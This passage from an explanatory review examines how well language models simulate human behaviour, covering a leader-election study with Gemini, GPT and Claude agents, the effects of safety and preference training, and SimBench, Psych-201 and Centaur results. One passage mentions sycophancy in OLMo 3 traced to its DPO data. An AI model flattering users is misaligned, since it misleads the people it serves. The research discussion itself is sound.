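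This difference helps to reconcile SimBench with Psych-201, which scored the probabilities directly. It also matters for simulated groups, because if every agent answers for itself, the group will have the narrow range of the model's own answers. A researcher could instead ask the model to estimate how opinions are divided and then assign views to the agents in those proportions, though the agents might not keep those views once they started talking.

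### Electing a leader

Group decisions depend on how members judge one another as well as on their own opinions. To study this, Qian, Tsai and colleagues (2025), in *To Mask or to Mirror*, had 748 people elect leaders in groups of four. Each group first discussed a survival exercise called Lost at Sea by text chat. Members then rated their willingness to lead, and the group chose a leader from the most willing. Everyone also completed a survival task alone, and the leader's score on that task determined the group's reward. Members saw one another's names, pronouns and avatars in 88 groups, and animal aliases in the other 99.

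The researchers built a matching group of agents for each human group, using small models from three developers: Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku. Each agent received one participant's background and read the human group's discussion. The agents then did the task and voted, but never talked to one another.

The table shows how far the elected leader's score fell short of the best member's. The last two columns cover only the 88 groups with visible identities. The tie counts are minimums because they include only ties between a man and someone who was not a man.

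| Group members | Shortfall, identities visible | Shortfall, aliases | Groups with a tie for best score | Male leaders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 14.5% | 10.7% | 32 | 65% |
| Gemini | 10.7% | 9.3% | 45 | 61% |
| GPT | 8.0% | 9.5% | 58 | 50% |
| Claude | 2.0% | 4.2% | 82 | 57% |

When identities were visible, Gemini's groups elected the same leader as the matching human group 46% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. GPT's groups also matched the humans more often than chance. Claude's groups did not, but they came much closer to electing the best member. Qian and colleagues describe Gemini and GPT as mirrors of human bias and Claude as a mask that hides it.

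However, Claude's groups had an easier choice. At least two members tied for the best score in 82 or more of the 88 groups, so electing one of the best members required less judgment. The Claude agents' scores also varied less than half as much as the humans', so Claude's groups may have elected well partly because their members were so alike. Even relative to this smaller spread, Claude's shortfall was only about a third of the humans', so uniformity probably isn't the whole explanation.

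Claude also wasn't consistently fairer. When the agents saw only aliases, 73% of Claude groups elected a man, compared with 55% of human groups. Qian and colleagues suggest that Claude corrects for bias only when identities are visible. Training against discrimination could produce this pattern, but the three models differ in many other ways, and the study didn't compare them with their base versions.

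Whether Claude's difference from human behaviour is a fault depends on what it is used for. A researcher studying why groups pass over capable women needs simulated agents that make the same mistake. A developer whose assistant helps a company choose team leaders presumably wants it to avoid that mistake, and may have trained it to do so.

### What safety training contributes

It is tempting to blame safety training for all of this, because discouraging hostility and prejudice is part of its purpose. Taillandier, Zucker and colleagues (2026), in *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap*, a review of language models in social simulation, distinguish three reasons why simulated people may be too alike or too agreeable:

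- Pretraining text contains more from some groups than others, especially English-speaking Westerners. A model that knows little about a character tends to fall back on the views most common in that text.
- Instruction tuning and preference training narrow the range of a model's answers.
- Safety training discourages partisan, hostile or unconventional behaviour, so agents tend towards polite agreement.

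Only the third reason is specific to safety training. Taillandier and colleagues support it with other researchers' studies rather than testing it themselves. They also treat sycophancy as a side effect of safety training, although the experiments on OLMo 3 traced much of its sycophancy to the choice of models that wrote the preferred and rejected responses in its DPO data.

Psych-201 provides some evidence that safety training is not the main cause of the loss of fit to human behaviour. Post-training reduced the fit most on language tasks, such as deciding whether "seaplane" is a word, which involve no conflict to suppress or request to refuse. Models trained to process images also lost some fit. A reluctance to portray bad behaviour can't explain these losses, though safety training could still have contributed through side effects on the model's weights.

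SimBench covers more sensitive subjects, and Hu and colleagues report that even the best models did very badly on Machiavellianism (a willingness to manipulate others), conspiracy beliefs and the rating of jokes. They suggest that training models against unacceptable views makes people who hold them harder to simulate. The detailed scores only partly fit this explanation. The five best models all scored below zero on Machiavellianism, but they also did so on rating jokes, for which safety training is a less obvious cause. On conspiracy beliefs they scored between 16 and 33, not far from their results on some ordinary surveys. GPT-4.1 scored 61.9 on a questionnaire about right-wing authoritarianism, one of its best results. All five models were tuned, so these scores can't show what tuning changed.

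A better test would be to train the same model with and without safety examples, then compare how accurately each version simulates people's answers to questions on hostile and harmless subjects. People would have to disagree as much on one set of questions as on the other. Tuning generally makes simulations less accurate where people disagree, and if the hostile questions were more divisive, that effect could look like a specific suppression of prejudice. If leaving out the safety examples improved accuracy only on the hostile questions, safety training would be the likely cause of the lower accuracy there.

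### How realistic a simulation has to be

Researchers disagree about whether these weaknesses make simulated groups unusable or only limit their uses. Taillandier and colleagues take the second view. They consider language models well suited to educational games, where believable characters matter more than accurate ones. They also accept the models as a source of hypotheses, provided the results hold across different models and prompt wordings. They would use a language model to explain causes only as one part of a simulation with explicit rules. They see no sound basis for using one alone to forecast an election or quantify a policy's effects.

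Researchers often give each agent a biography to make a simulated group more diverse, but this may not help much. In Psych-201, details such as age, nationality and education made almost no difference to how well a model predicted a person's behaviour, whether or not the model was tuned. In SimBench, Hu and colleagues found that five leading models did worse when asked to simulate a specific part of the population. Scores fell by an average of 9.9 points for groups defined by religious practice and 5.0 for political groups, but only 1.2 for groups defined by gender. The study used questions on which such groups differed most, so the typical loss is probably smaller, but a realistic simulated public should disagree about religion and politics.

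Stronger instructions can make a model exaggerate. Taillandier and colleagues cite evidence that models pushed to play distinctive characters turn them into caricatures. A researcher who demands conflict from a tuned model may therefore get an exaggerated quarrel that is no more realistic than false agreement.

Tuned agents in a simulated group can also appear to conform when they agree only because they started with the same preferred answers. To check for this, Taillandier and colleagues propose replacing the agents with simple ones that make the same choices at the same rates but never interact. If the second group agrees just as much, there is little reason to attribute the agreement to the agents' conversations.

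Researchers could also choose or train a different model. Binz and colleagues tested Centaur, a version of Llama trained further on the human choices in Psych-101. It fitted people's choices better even on tasks outside its training, with an average improvement of 0.28, more than twice the average loss from instruction tuning. This is good evidence that further training doesn't have to make a model less human-like.

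Centaur is less impressive on SimBench, where it scored 8.5. That is better than the base version of Llama 3.1 70B, but the ordinary instruction-tuned version scored 16.6. Hu and colleagues attribute the two gains to different strengths. Centaur keeps more of the base model's ability to represent disagreement, while the instruction-tuned version does better where people agree. They suggest a good simulator would need both strengths. It would also have to reproduce people's prejudices where the data contain them, so developers would have reason to keep it separate from their public assistants.
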